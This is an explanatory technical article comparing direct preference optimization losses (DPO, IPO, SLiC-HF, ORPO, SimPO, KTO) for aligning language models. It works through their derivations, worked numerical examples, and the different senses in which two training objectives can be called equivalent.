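# Judging whether a new alignment training objective differs from existing ones

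## What is a preference loss, and why are there so many?

A preference loss is a formula for training a language model on judgments of the form "this response is better than that one". It takes the probabilities the model gives to the two responses and returns a number that is small when the model favors the better one. Training adjusts the model to lower that number. Developers use preference losses late in training an AI assistant, once the model already writes fluently. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the best-known one, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Researchers have since proposed dozens of others and presented most of them as improvements. Some of these train a model differently from DPO, while others restate it or change a setting it already had, and readers can't tell which from the names and formulas alone.

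### From pretrained model to assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not follow instructions, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. It may well answer a question with a list of further questions.

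Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of that. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue next-token training on them. But this gives the model only examples to imitate, not examples to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses in a public dialogue dataset. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones, even though the rejected responses were not in the training data.

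Preference pairs supply the missing half. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better, and such comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to fit a reward model: a language model with an altered last layer, so that it outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To get from scores to predicted judgments they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

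$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring the first. That chance rises to 73% if the first scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Fitting the reward model means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other. Adding 10 to both scores for the same prompt doesn't change this loss, because it depends only on the gap between them, and DPO relies on this property.

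Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model (the "policy", $\pi$, in the jargon of the field) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability toward whatever scored well. What training maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from it. Beta controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without it, the policy can drift toward odd responses that the reward model scores too highly, or settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

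PPO training holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward is still to come), and it generates new text at every step. In 2023, many groups outside the large labs struggled to get it to work at all.

### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution on paper, and researchers knew it before 2023. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards.

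First, the solution. The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so it fits inside the same average as the reward. Dividing everything by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The denominator is not a probability distribution, since its values do not add up to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the division does not change which policy is best. And a KL divergence is never negative and hits zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is

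$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula reweights each of the reference model's responses by its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

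$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the gap between two rewards counts there, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and so the incomputable part cancels. What remains is $\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

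This is the reward model's loss with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy, a change of variables called a reparameterization. Training needs no separate reward model, no sampling and no reinforcement learning. It uses offline data, meaning responses collected beforehand.

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their derivation guarantees only that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, the policy that each would reach with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. It doesn't cover how training approaches that optimum, or where training stops when the dataset is finite.

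### One pair, with numbers

Suppose judges preferred summary A, which has 50 tokens, to summary B, which has 40. The probability of a whole response is tiny, so it is easier to use its natural logarithm. Say the reference model's log probabilities are $a_0 = -42$ for A and $b_0 = -40$ for B, so it is about 7 times as likely to write B, the worse summary, as A. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the margin is 0, the implied chance that A is better is 50%, and the loss is 0.693.

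Some steps later, the policy gives A a log probability of $a = -41$ and B one of $b = -44$. A has gained 1 and B has lost 4, so the margin $m$ is 5. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, the implied chance that A is better is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, and the loss is 0.474. Each update pushes A up and B down with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which has fallen from 0.05 to 0.038. The weight keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

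The loss depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the margin. If the policy had moved to $-45$ and $-48$, both summaries would be less likely than at the start, but the loss would still be 0.474. Nathan Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the preferred response can lose probability in real DPO runs while the margin widens.

### What the later losses meant to fix

The table shows DPO and five of its best-known alternatives in this example's notation, with the value of each loss before and after the change just described.

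| Loss | Formula for one pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| IPO | $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | 25 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - a + b) - \lambda c$ | 3 | 0 |
| ORPO | $-\bar a - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{o_a}{o_b}\right)$ | 0.897 | 0.869 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar a - \beta\bar b - \gamma)$ | 0.787 | 0.664 |
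| KTO | $1-\sigma(\beta(a-a_0-z))\ +\ 1-\sigma(\beta(z-b+b_0))$ | 1.000 | 0.878 |

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are log probabilities per token, $c$ is the log probability of a fine-tuning target (omitted from the SLiC-HF figures), $o = p/(1-p)$ is the odds for a per-token probability $p = e^{\bar a}$ or $e^{\bar b}$, and $z$ is the policy's current KL divergence from the reference, which is 0 before and 1 after in the example. Beta is 0.1 except in SimPO, where it is 2; $\delta$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and ORPO's $\lambda$ is 0.1. The losses have different scales, so their values can't be compared across rows. It is more informative that two of the losses have reached zero and the rest have not.

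IPO (identity preference optimization) was designed to reduce overfitting. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when every recorded judgment favors A over B. The Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce unanimity only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO's optimum gives B a probability of zero whatever beta is, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Unanimity is common. If 80% of people would prefer A but the dataset holds a single judgment of the pair, in favor of A, the recorded preference is 100%. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared one that has a target margin of $1/(2\beta)$. In the example the target is 5, which the policy has just reached, so IPO would now penalize any further widening. The argument is mathematically sound, but the experiments supporting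 it used toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also identifies a drawback: using one target for all pairs strengthens the training signal on near-ties and weakens it on clear-cut cases.

Other researchers wanted to reduce the memory and tuning that PPO requires. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proposed sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback in *SLiC-HF*, which came out in the same month as DPO. The first term of the loss is a hinge that falls linearly until A is likelier than B by $\delta$ in log probability, and then stays flat. The second term continues ordinary fine-tuning on a target text, which keeps the policy near its starting point, as the KL penalty does, but without a second copy of the model in memory.

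ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) merges preference training into supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues had seen fine-tuning raise the probability of rejected responses as well as preferred ones, and reasoned that a mild penalty on the rejected responses during fine-tuning would be enough. ORPO therefore has no reference model and no separate fine-tuning stage before preference training.

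SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model, partly to save memory. Another reason, given in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), is that DPO's margin does not govern what a deployed model writes, since the model generates from its own probabilities without a reference model. In the paper's DPO runs, the preferred response had the higher log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore trains on log probability per token, with a target lead of $\gamma$ for the preferred response. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log probability. In the example, the reference model gives B the higher total ($-40$ against $-42$) but A the higher log probability per token ($-0.84$ against $-1.00$), so by SimPO's measure the model had the pair in the right order before training began.

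KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) scores each response separately, so it doesn't need pairs. Comparisons are scarce and expensive, whereas a business may have plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the loss in *KTO* to use those clicks. Its shape comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, which here is $z$. In the example, A has gained 1, but the policy as a whole has also drifted by 1, so A's term is still 0.5, where it started. The loss therefore does not improve when a good response becomes more likely only because the model has shifted indiscriminately.

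*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an alternative to preference losses that doesn't use stored pairs. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO is a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources because it uses the group's mean in place of the value model.

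### How the family grew

According to Lambert, it took until the fall of 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked for DPO, and then the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 led to a surge of interest. In May 2024, Meng and colleagues listed nine objectives in one table. By March 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covered DPO and its variants. A year later, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, released a software framework for comparing 51 post-training algorithms under identical conditions, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning methods. Li's table of DPO-style losses has 20 entries, all from 2024 except DPO itself.

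Different methods have started to share names. ODPO means "online DPO" in Li's table but DPO "with an offset" in Lambert's lecture. New methods also keep appearing. *MaPPO* (2025) appeared in July and argues that all DPO-style variants reduce preference learning to binary classification. *InSPO* (2025) followed in December, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) in February.

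There are many preference losses partly because the DPO loss has many replaceable parts. A researcher can change the link function (the curve that turns a margin into a loss), drop the reference model, divide by response length, add an offset, weight some pairs more than others, or add a fine-tuning term. Each combination produces a new formula and usually gets a new acronym, although several of these formulas are special cases of a single one.

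The other reason is that new losses are easy to write and quick to test. The core of DPO is four lines of code: subtract one of the policy's log probabilities from the other, do the same for the reference model, take the difference between the two results, and apply the logistic loss. Lambert says a variant is often a one-line change. In Li's framework, a newcomer has to write only the loss function, and the roughly 240 training runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 hours of GPU time, or about an hour each.

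Data are free as well. UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences labeled by an AI model, helped start the DPO era, and Hong, Meng, Ethayarajh and their colleagues all trained on it. Judging is automatic. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard test, the model answers 805 questions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model wins. MT-Bench, another popular test, has 80 questions. A researcher could plausibly go from an idea to a results table within a week, without hiring annotators.

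### Everyone reports a gain

Papers that introduce a new preference loss nearly always report results that favor it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, human raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of an older PPO model 66% of the time. Hong and colleagues reported that ORPO beat models trained with RLHF and DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO at model sizes from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

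These results measure different things. Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with PPO outputs from another group's earlier work, which used a model with a different architecture. SLiC-HF's summaries were also somewhat longer, and its advantage over PPO mostly disappeared when length was held equal. In one of Hong and colleagues' headline comparisons, a Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, while the DPO-trained Zephyr-Beta scored 10.99%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about one point, and Zephyr's developers had first fine-tuned it on different data. Li complains that every paper in the literature uses its own base models, datasets and tests.

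The results for KTO show how little a reader can learn from such reports. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Zephyr's fine-tuned model, trained it on UltraFeedback, and got 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with KTO against 40.0% with DPO. Meng and colleagues also followed the Zephyr recipe and used UltraFeedback, but scored the models on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length. KTO scored 13.1% and DPO 15.1%. IPO (11.8%) and ORPO (14.7%), which were also meant to improve on DPO, scored below it too. The two findings do not strictly conflict, since one test uses mathematics problems and the other uses chat responses judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and each group chose its own settings. But a developer who reads both papers still cannot tell whether KTO is better than DPO, or whether the loss had much to do with either result.

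## What could it mean to call two objectives the same?

Researchers use the word "equivalent" for several relations between objectives. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, prove an "equivalence of optimal solutions" between offline preference losses and RLHF. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, counts two methods as equivalent if they rank responses in the same order and lead to the same best decisions. Neither relation guarantees that two training runs will produce the same model. So the claim that a new loss "is just DPO" can be true under one definition of equivalence and false under another.

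### From identical formulas to indistinguishable models

In the strictest sense, two objectives are the same if algebra turns one formula into the other. DPO's loss appears in papers both as $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ and as $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, which are equal for every policy and every preference pair.

In a slightly looser sense, two objectives are the same if changing a setting makes them equivalent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote IPO as $(m-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, and Tang and colleagues write it as $(\beta m-1)^2$. With beta at 0.1, the target margin is 5 in the first formula and 10 in the second. Doubling beta in the second formula moves its target to 5, and the two losses then differ only by a constant factor of 25. Under plain gradient descent, this factor has the same effect as a different learning rate, and the Adam family of optimizers, which trains most language models, largely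 cancels it. But a reader who compares results at beta = 0.1 across the two papers is comparing different objectives.

Two losses with different formulas can also have the same optimum. Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer response A to response B. DPO's average loss is lowest at a margin of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the exponential loss, $e^{-\beta m}$, the best margin is half as large, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). The exponential loss with beta at 0.05 therefore has the same best margin as DPO with beta at 0.1, for every $p$ between 0 and 1. But no choice of beta turns one curve into the other. On a pair with a margin of $-50$, where the policy strongly favors the response that annotators rejected, the exponential loss has a gradient about six times as large as DPO's. A few mislabeled pairs could therefore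 influence training much more under the exponential loss.

Tang and colleagues' theorem is also about optima. They prove that each offline loss shares an optimum with RLHF if developers fit RLHF's reward model with that same loss. DPO matches RLHF with a logistic reward model, and IPO matches RLHF with a squared-loss reward model. DPO and IPO don't generally share an optimum with each other, and the theorem doesn't imply that they do.

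An even looser sense is "same ranking", where the two optimal policies put responses in the same order by score (for DPO, the log probability ratio to the reference model), but the gaps between the scores can differ.

In the loosest sense, two objectives are the same if nobody can tell apart the models trained with them. Whether anyone can depends heavily on the test. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and two models a point apart would be indistinguishable. A larger or more specialized test might distinguish them.

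Two objectives with identical formulas share an optimum, and two that share an optimum share a ranking, but neither implication holds in reverse. Identical formulas also produce indistinguishable models, apart from random variation between runs. Objectives that share only an optimum or a ranking may not produce them, because training can stop well short of the optimum or approach it by different routes. Unrelated objectives can also produce indistinguishable models if, say, the learning rate is so low that neither run changes the model much.

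### Same gradients at every step

Two objectives can also be called the same if they have the same gradients, because training uses only the gradient of a loss, not its value. Two runs that start from the same model and use the same optimizer and the same gradients at every step end at the same model. This sense of sameness is broader than having the same formula, because different formulas can have identical gradients.

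For example, two penalties for drifting from the reference model can have different values but the same slope. One is the KL divergence, which is an average log ratio, and the other is half the variance of that log ratio. Suppose there are only two possible responses, which the reference model writes equally often and the policy writes 80% and 20% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.193 and the variance penalty is 0.154. But if the variance penalty is computed on responses from the current policy, and training treats them as fixed samples, its slope with respect to the policy's log-odds is 0.222, the same as the KL divergence's. Tang and colleagues derive this match in general, up to a constant factor.

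With stored responses, the gradients of the two penalties no longer match. In a toy example by Tang and colleagues, both penalties were zero when the policy equaled the reference, but the squared penalty also had low points far from the reference, where training could get stuck. So whether two penalties have the same gradients can depend on where the responses come from as well as on the formulas.

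### Three losses, one pair

The gap between "same ranking" and "same optimum" is easiest to see with a single pair. Write $u=\beta m$ for the scaled margin and $f$ for the link function. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer A, the average loss is

$$p\,f(u) + (1-p)\,f(-u)$$

For the logistic loss, the slope of this average is zero when $\sigma(u)=p$, so the best scaled margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the squared loss, $(u-1)^2$, the average is $u^2-2(2p-1)u+1$, which is lowest at $u=2p-1$. For the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-u)$, the average is a straight line between $-1$ and $1$. If most annotators prefer A, the average falls until $u=1$ and then rises, so the best value is 1 regardless of the size of the majority.

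| Annotators who prefer A | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 1 | 1 or more |

The hinge column uses Tang and colleagues' simplified version of SLiC, which compares the policy with a reference model and leaves out the fine-tuning term.

All the signs are positive, so all three losses move the policy toward A, but by different amounts. With beta at 1, the logistic loss multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5 when 60% of annotators prefer A, and by 99 when 99% do. The squared loss multiplies them by 1.2 and 2.7. The hinge loss multiplies them by 2.7 in both cases. The logistic and squared margins determine the percentage of annotators who preferred A, but the hinge margin shows only which response the majority preferred.

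Retuning beta can't remove these differences, because it multiplies every margin in a column by the same number. When annotators are almost evenly split, the logistic margin is about twice the squared one, so doubling DPO's beta makes the two margins nearly equal. When 99% prefer the same response, the logistic margin is 4.7 times as large, and doubling beta still leaves it more than twice as large.

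When 100% of preferences favor one response, comparing losses by their optimum is difficult, because the logistic loss has no finite optimum, the squared loss has exactly one, and the hinge loss is minimized by any scaled margin of at least 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix this weakness of the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues trained small policies on three possible responses with unanimous preferences. With the logistic and exponential losses, the policy learned to always choose the top response even though beta was 1, while with the squared and hinge losses it stayed closer to the reference. In practice, margins stay finite because a real language model can't fit each pair separately and training stops after a finite number of steps.

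### Why so many losses give the same ranking

Preference learning is a form of classification. The input is a pair of responses, the label records which one annotators preferred, and the sign of the margin is the prediction. Ideally, training would minimize the share of wrong signs. But the error on each pair is flat except for a jump where the margin is zero, so it has no useful gradient, and researchers replace it with a more gradual curve. Two decades ago, statisticians worked out when minimizing such a replacement also minimizes the share of wrong signs.

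Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for any $p$ other than one half, restricting the margin to zero or the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable average loss. A convex curve (one whose slope never decreases) meets this condition exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. The slope of the average loss there is $(2p-1)f'(0)$. If most annotators prefer A, this is negative, so raising the margin slightly above zero lowers the average loss. The average loss is also convex, so no negative margin can give a lower loss than zero does. The logistic, squared and hinge curves have slopes of $-0.5$, $-2$ and $-1$ at zero, so all three qualify.

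The slope at zero does need to be well defined. Bartlett and colleagues describe a convex, decreasing curve that is twice as steep just below zero as just above it. With that curve, the best margin is exactly zero, a tie, even with a 60% majority for A.

Calibrated losses also differ in how tightly a nearly minimal loss limits the error rate. If the average loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the error rate is at most 1 percentage point above its own minimum with the hinge loss and at most 10 points with the squared loss. For the logistic loss, a formula in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of about 14 points.

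All of this assumes unlimited data and a predictor that can be any function. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that no such guarantee holds across all datasets for classes of functions resembling neural networks. Their proof uses a dataset with a single pair of near-identical responses. Every model in the class gives the two almost the same score, so a model that fails to separate them still has nearly the lowest possible loss. This is a worst case, and a wrong order matters least when responses are nearly identical, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training ranks responses badly.

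Another assumption, that margins can be set separately for each input as in ordinary classification, fails even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. Preference margins are differences between scores, so the margins for A over B and B over C determine the margin for A over C. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) proved that, in a closely related ranking problem, the hinge loss can miss the correct ranking despite being calibrated, while the logistic loss recovers it.

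Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 55% and A to C 64.7%, and the dataset holds each comparison equally often. The hinge loss on each pair is lowest when the preferred response scores one point higher, but this can't hold for all three pairs, because A would then score two points above C. The total hinge loss is lowest when A scores one point above B, and B and C score the same. The logistic loss recovers all three percentages. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that any calibrated loss ranks all responses correctly. The hinge loss is an exception, because it ties B and C even though annotators prefer B.

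Even the logistic loss recovers the percentages only because they happen to be compatible. As Wills and colleagues explain, scores can reproduce preferences among three responses only if the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to the log-odds for A over C. They do here, since 0.41 plus 0.20 is 0.61. If annotators preferred A to C 90% of the time, the log-odds for A over C would be 2.20, and no set of scores would fit, however large the model. The losses would trade off the errors differently, and the exponential loss would no longer share an optimum with DPO. So whether two losses have the same optimum can depend on the dataset.

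### Raising or lowering every score for a prompt

Shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount can change a pointwise loss but not a pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores. In the earlier example with two summaries, lowering both log probabilities by 4 left DPO's loss at 0.474. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) classes Cal-DPO as pointwise. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to a DPO-style loss, which pull the preferred response's log ratio toward $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ and the rejected response's toward $-\frac{1}{2\beta}$. With beta at 0.1, the same shift raises Cal-DPO's loss from 17 to 73. KTO's loss also rises, but only from 0.878 to 0.888 if its reference point stays fixed.

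The rule applies to whatever score a loss uses. SimPO is pairwise, but its score is the log probability per token, so subtracting 4 from each summary's total log probability lowers the 40-token summary's score more than the 50-token one's. SimPO's loss therefore falls slightly, from 0.664 to 0.644.

A policy can lower the log probability of every response in the dataset. Since probabilities must sum to 1, the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody labeled.

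### Who needs which sense

A theorist studying what a method learns from unlimited data needs "same optimum", because a proof about one loss's optimal policy then also applies to the other's. "Same ranking" supports weaker theorems. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model orders responses correctly, its optimal policy earns more true reward on average than the reference model. The size of the improvement depends on the reward gaps between responses.

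An engineer might call two objectives the same if the trained models perform similarly on the tests that matter, once each loss has had the same amount of tuning. "Same after changing a setting" also matters to an engineer, because a retuned beta can be mistaken for a better method. When Tang and colleagues tried six link functions on a summarization task with a synthetic judge, the peak win rates were similar, but the squared loss peaked at a beta of about 1 and most of the others nearer 10. An engineer who swapped the loss and kept the old beta might see a change in quality and attribute it to the new loss rather than to the choice of beta.

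Someone concerned with rare harmful behavior needs a much stricter standard than "same ranking". Suppose the reference model writes a harmful response once for every 1,000 times it writes a safe one, 99% of annotators prefer the safe one, and beta is 1. The harmful response then appears about once per 99,000 safe ones at the logistic optimum, but about once per 2,700 at the squared and hinge optima. Over 100 million such prompts, the logistic loss would lead to roughly 1,000 harmful responses and each of the other two to roughly 37,000, even though all three losses rank the pair identically. A test with 805 of these prompts would most likely find no harmful responses from any of the three trained models.

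A shared optimum is not enough either if it covers only the responses in the data. Both responses in a pair can lose probability while the margin between them widens. Two policies with the same DPO loss on every training pair could therefore differ in how often they write a harmful response that isn't in the dataset. Identical gradients, from the same starting model and data, would rule this out. Without them, a tester has to measure the behavior directly, and needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000.

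## Which losses turn out to be special cases of one formula?

DPO, IPO and the pairwise part of SLiC-HF are special cases of one formula that applies a convex function to the scaled margin $u=\beta m$. Researchers have since fitted many other methods, including SimPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO, into larger families. Membership in a family is informative only if the family fixes enough to exclude some methods, and some of these families fix almost nothing.

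### A function of preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described one of the earliest families, ΨPO (psi preference optimization), in October 2023. It keeps RLHF's KL penalty and replaces the reward with a function of how often people prefer a response:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $y'$ is a comparison response drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$, $p(y\succ y')$ is the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Members of the family differ only in $\Psi$.

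Suppose $\Psi$ turns a probability into log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the log-odds equal $r(y)-r(y')$. The average of $r(y')$ doesn't depend on the policy, so dropping it leaves RLHF's objective without changing which policy is best. DPO, RLHF and this version of ΨPO therefore have the same optimum. If instead $\Psi(p)=p$, the objective is the policy's win rate against $\mu$ minus the KL penalty, and IPO comes from this version.

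The match between DPO and the log-odds version of ΨPO depends on Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 55% and A to C 90%, so no set of scores fits. With beta at 1 and all three responses equally common, this version of ΨPO multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than C by 5.3, while DPO multiplies them by 4.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove in an appendix that DPO still shares an optimum with RLHF in such cases if the reward model has a finite best fit. Neither then matches this version of ΨPO.

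At the optimum of the win-rate version, the margin between two responses equals the difference between their win rates against $\mu$, divided by $\beta$. No dataset contains those win rates, but if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from $\mu$, fitting the margin to individual labels gives the same loss, up to a constant, as fitting it to the win rates. Each pair then counts twice, with a target of $1/\beta$ in one order and 0 in the other, so the best compromise is $1/(2\beta)$, which is IPO's target margin. Datasets that pair the best of several responses with the worst violate the independence assumption.

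This shortcut works because the average of zero-or-one labels is a win rate. It fails for most other choices of $\Psi$. For example, the log-odds of a single label are plus or minus infinity. So although ΨPO contains infinitely many objectives, the paper derived only one new loss that developers can use on stored pairs.

### A function of the margin

Tang and colleagues built their family, generalized preference optimization (GPO), from the loss rather than from the objective behind it. Every member has the form

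$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta m)\big]$$

The margin and its reference model stay fixed, and the curve $f$ varies. Tang and colleagues require $f$ to be convex and to slope downward at zero, which makes it classification-calibrated. They took six curves from the statistics of classification. Three give DPO, IPO and the simplified SLiC, and the other three give losses that nobody had tried on language models.

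One of the six, the Savage loss, breaks the family's convexity rule because it is not convex when $u$ is below about $-0.69$. It flattens out for pairs that the model ranks very wrongly. Statisticians value this shape because it limits the influence of a few mislabeled examples.

Tang and colleagues' theorem on equal optima shows that every loss in the family has the same optimum as RLHF using a reward model fitted by that loss. The proof repeats DPO's change of variables with $f$ in place of the logistic curve. It needs a minimum to exist but uses no other property of $f$, so the theorem also holds for bad losses. For example, the curve $(u+1)^2$ trains a model toward the responses that annotators rejected, and RLHF using a reward model fitted with that curve would do the same. The theorem means that developers can skip the reward model, but it gives no reason to think that a loss is good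 or that two losses in the family are similar.

### How much do the members resemble each other?

Near the start of training they resemble each other closely. Margins are still small then, and a Taylor expansion around zero approximates any smooth curve:

$$f(\beta m)\ \approx\ f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2m^2$$

The second term favors a wider margin, because $f'(0)$ is negative. If $f''(0)$ is positive, the third penalizes any departure from a margin of zero and so holds the policy near the reference. Completing the square turns the sum into a multiple of IPO's loss plus a constant:

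$$(\beta' m-1)^2, \qquad \beta'=\beta\left\lvert\frac{f''(0)}{f'(0)}\right\rvert$$

For the logistic curve, $f'(0)=-\frac12$ and $f''(0)=\frac14$, so $f''(0)/|f'(0)|=\frac12$. DPO with a beta of 0.1 therefore starts out like Tang and colleagues' version of IPO with a beta of 0.05. In the running example with two summaries, where the margin had grown to 5, DPO's exact loss is 0.4741 and the approximation is 0.4744.

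The approximation gets worse as the margin grows. At a margin of 20, the IPO loss that approximates DPO reaches its minimum and its gradient is zero, while DPO's gradient is still about a quarter of its initial size.

Tang and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human annotators to relabel a public summarization dataset. They then trained much smaller models on the new labels with each of the six losses, using betas from 0.01 to 100. Every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000, they used the same preference model to compare the trained model's summaries with those of a strong fixed policy.

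The win rates for all six losses followed similar curves when plotted against KL divergence. They rose as the model moved away from the reference, peaked at about the same KL divergence, and fell as the model overfitted to its training signal. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed small differences.

The table lists the best beta, which varied, alongside the ratio from the Taylor expansion and the behavior of each loss once $u$ passes 1.

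| Curve | $f(u)$ | Method | Ratio | Effect on margin beyond $u=1$ | Best beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | DPO | 1/2 | keeps widening it | about 10 |
| Squared | $(u-1)^2$ | IPO | 1 | narrows it | about 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-u)$ | SLiC | 0 | none | about 10 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | new | 1 | keeps widening it | about 10 |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | new | 1 | none | about 1 |
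| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | new | 1/2 | keeps widening it | about 10 |

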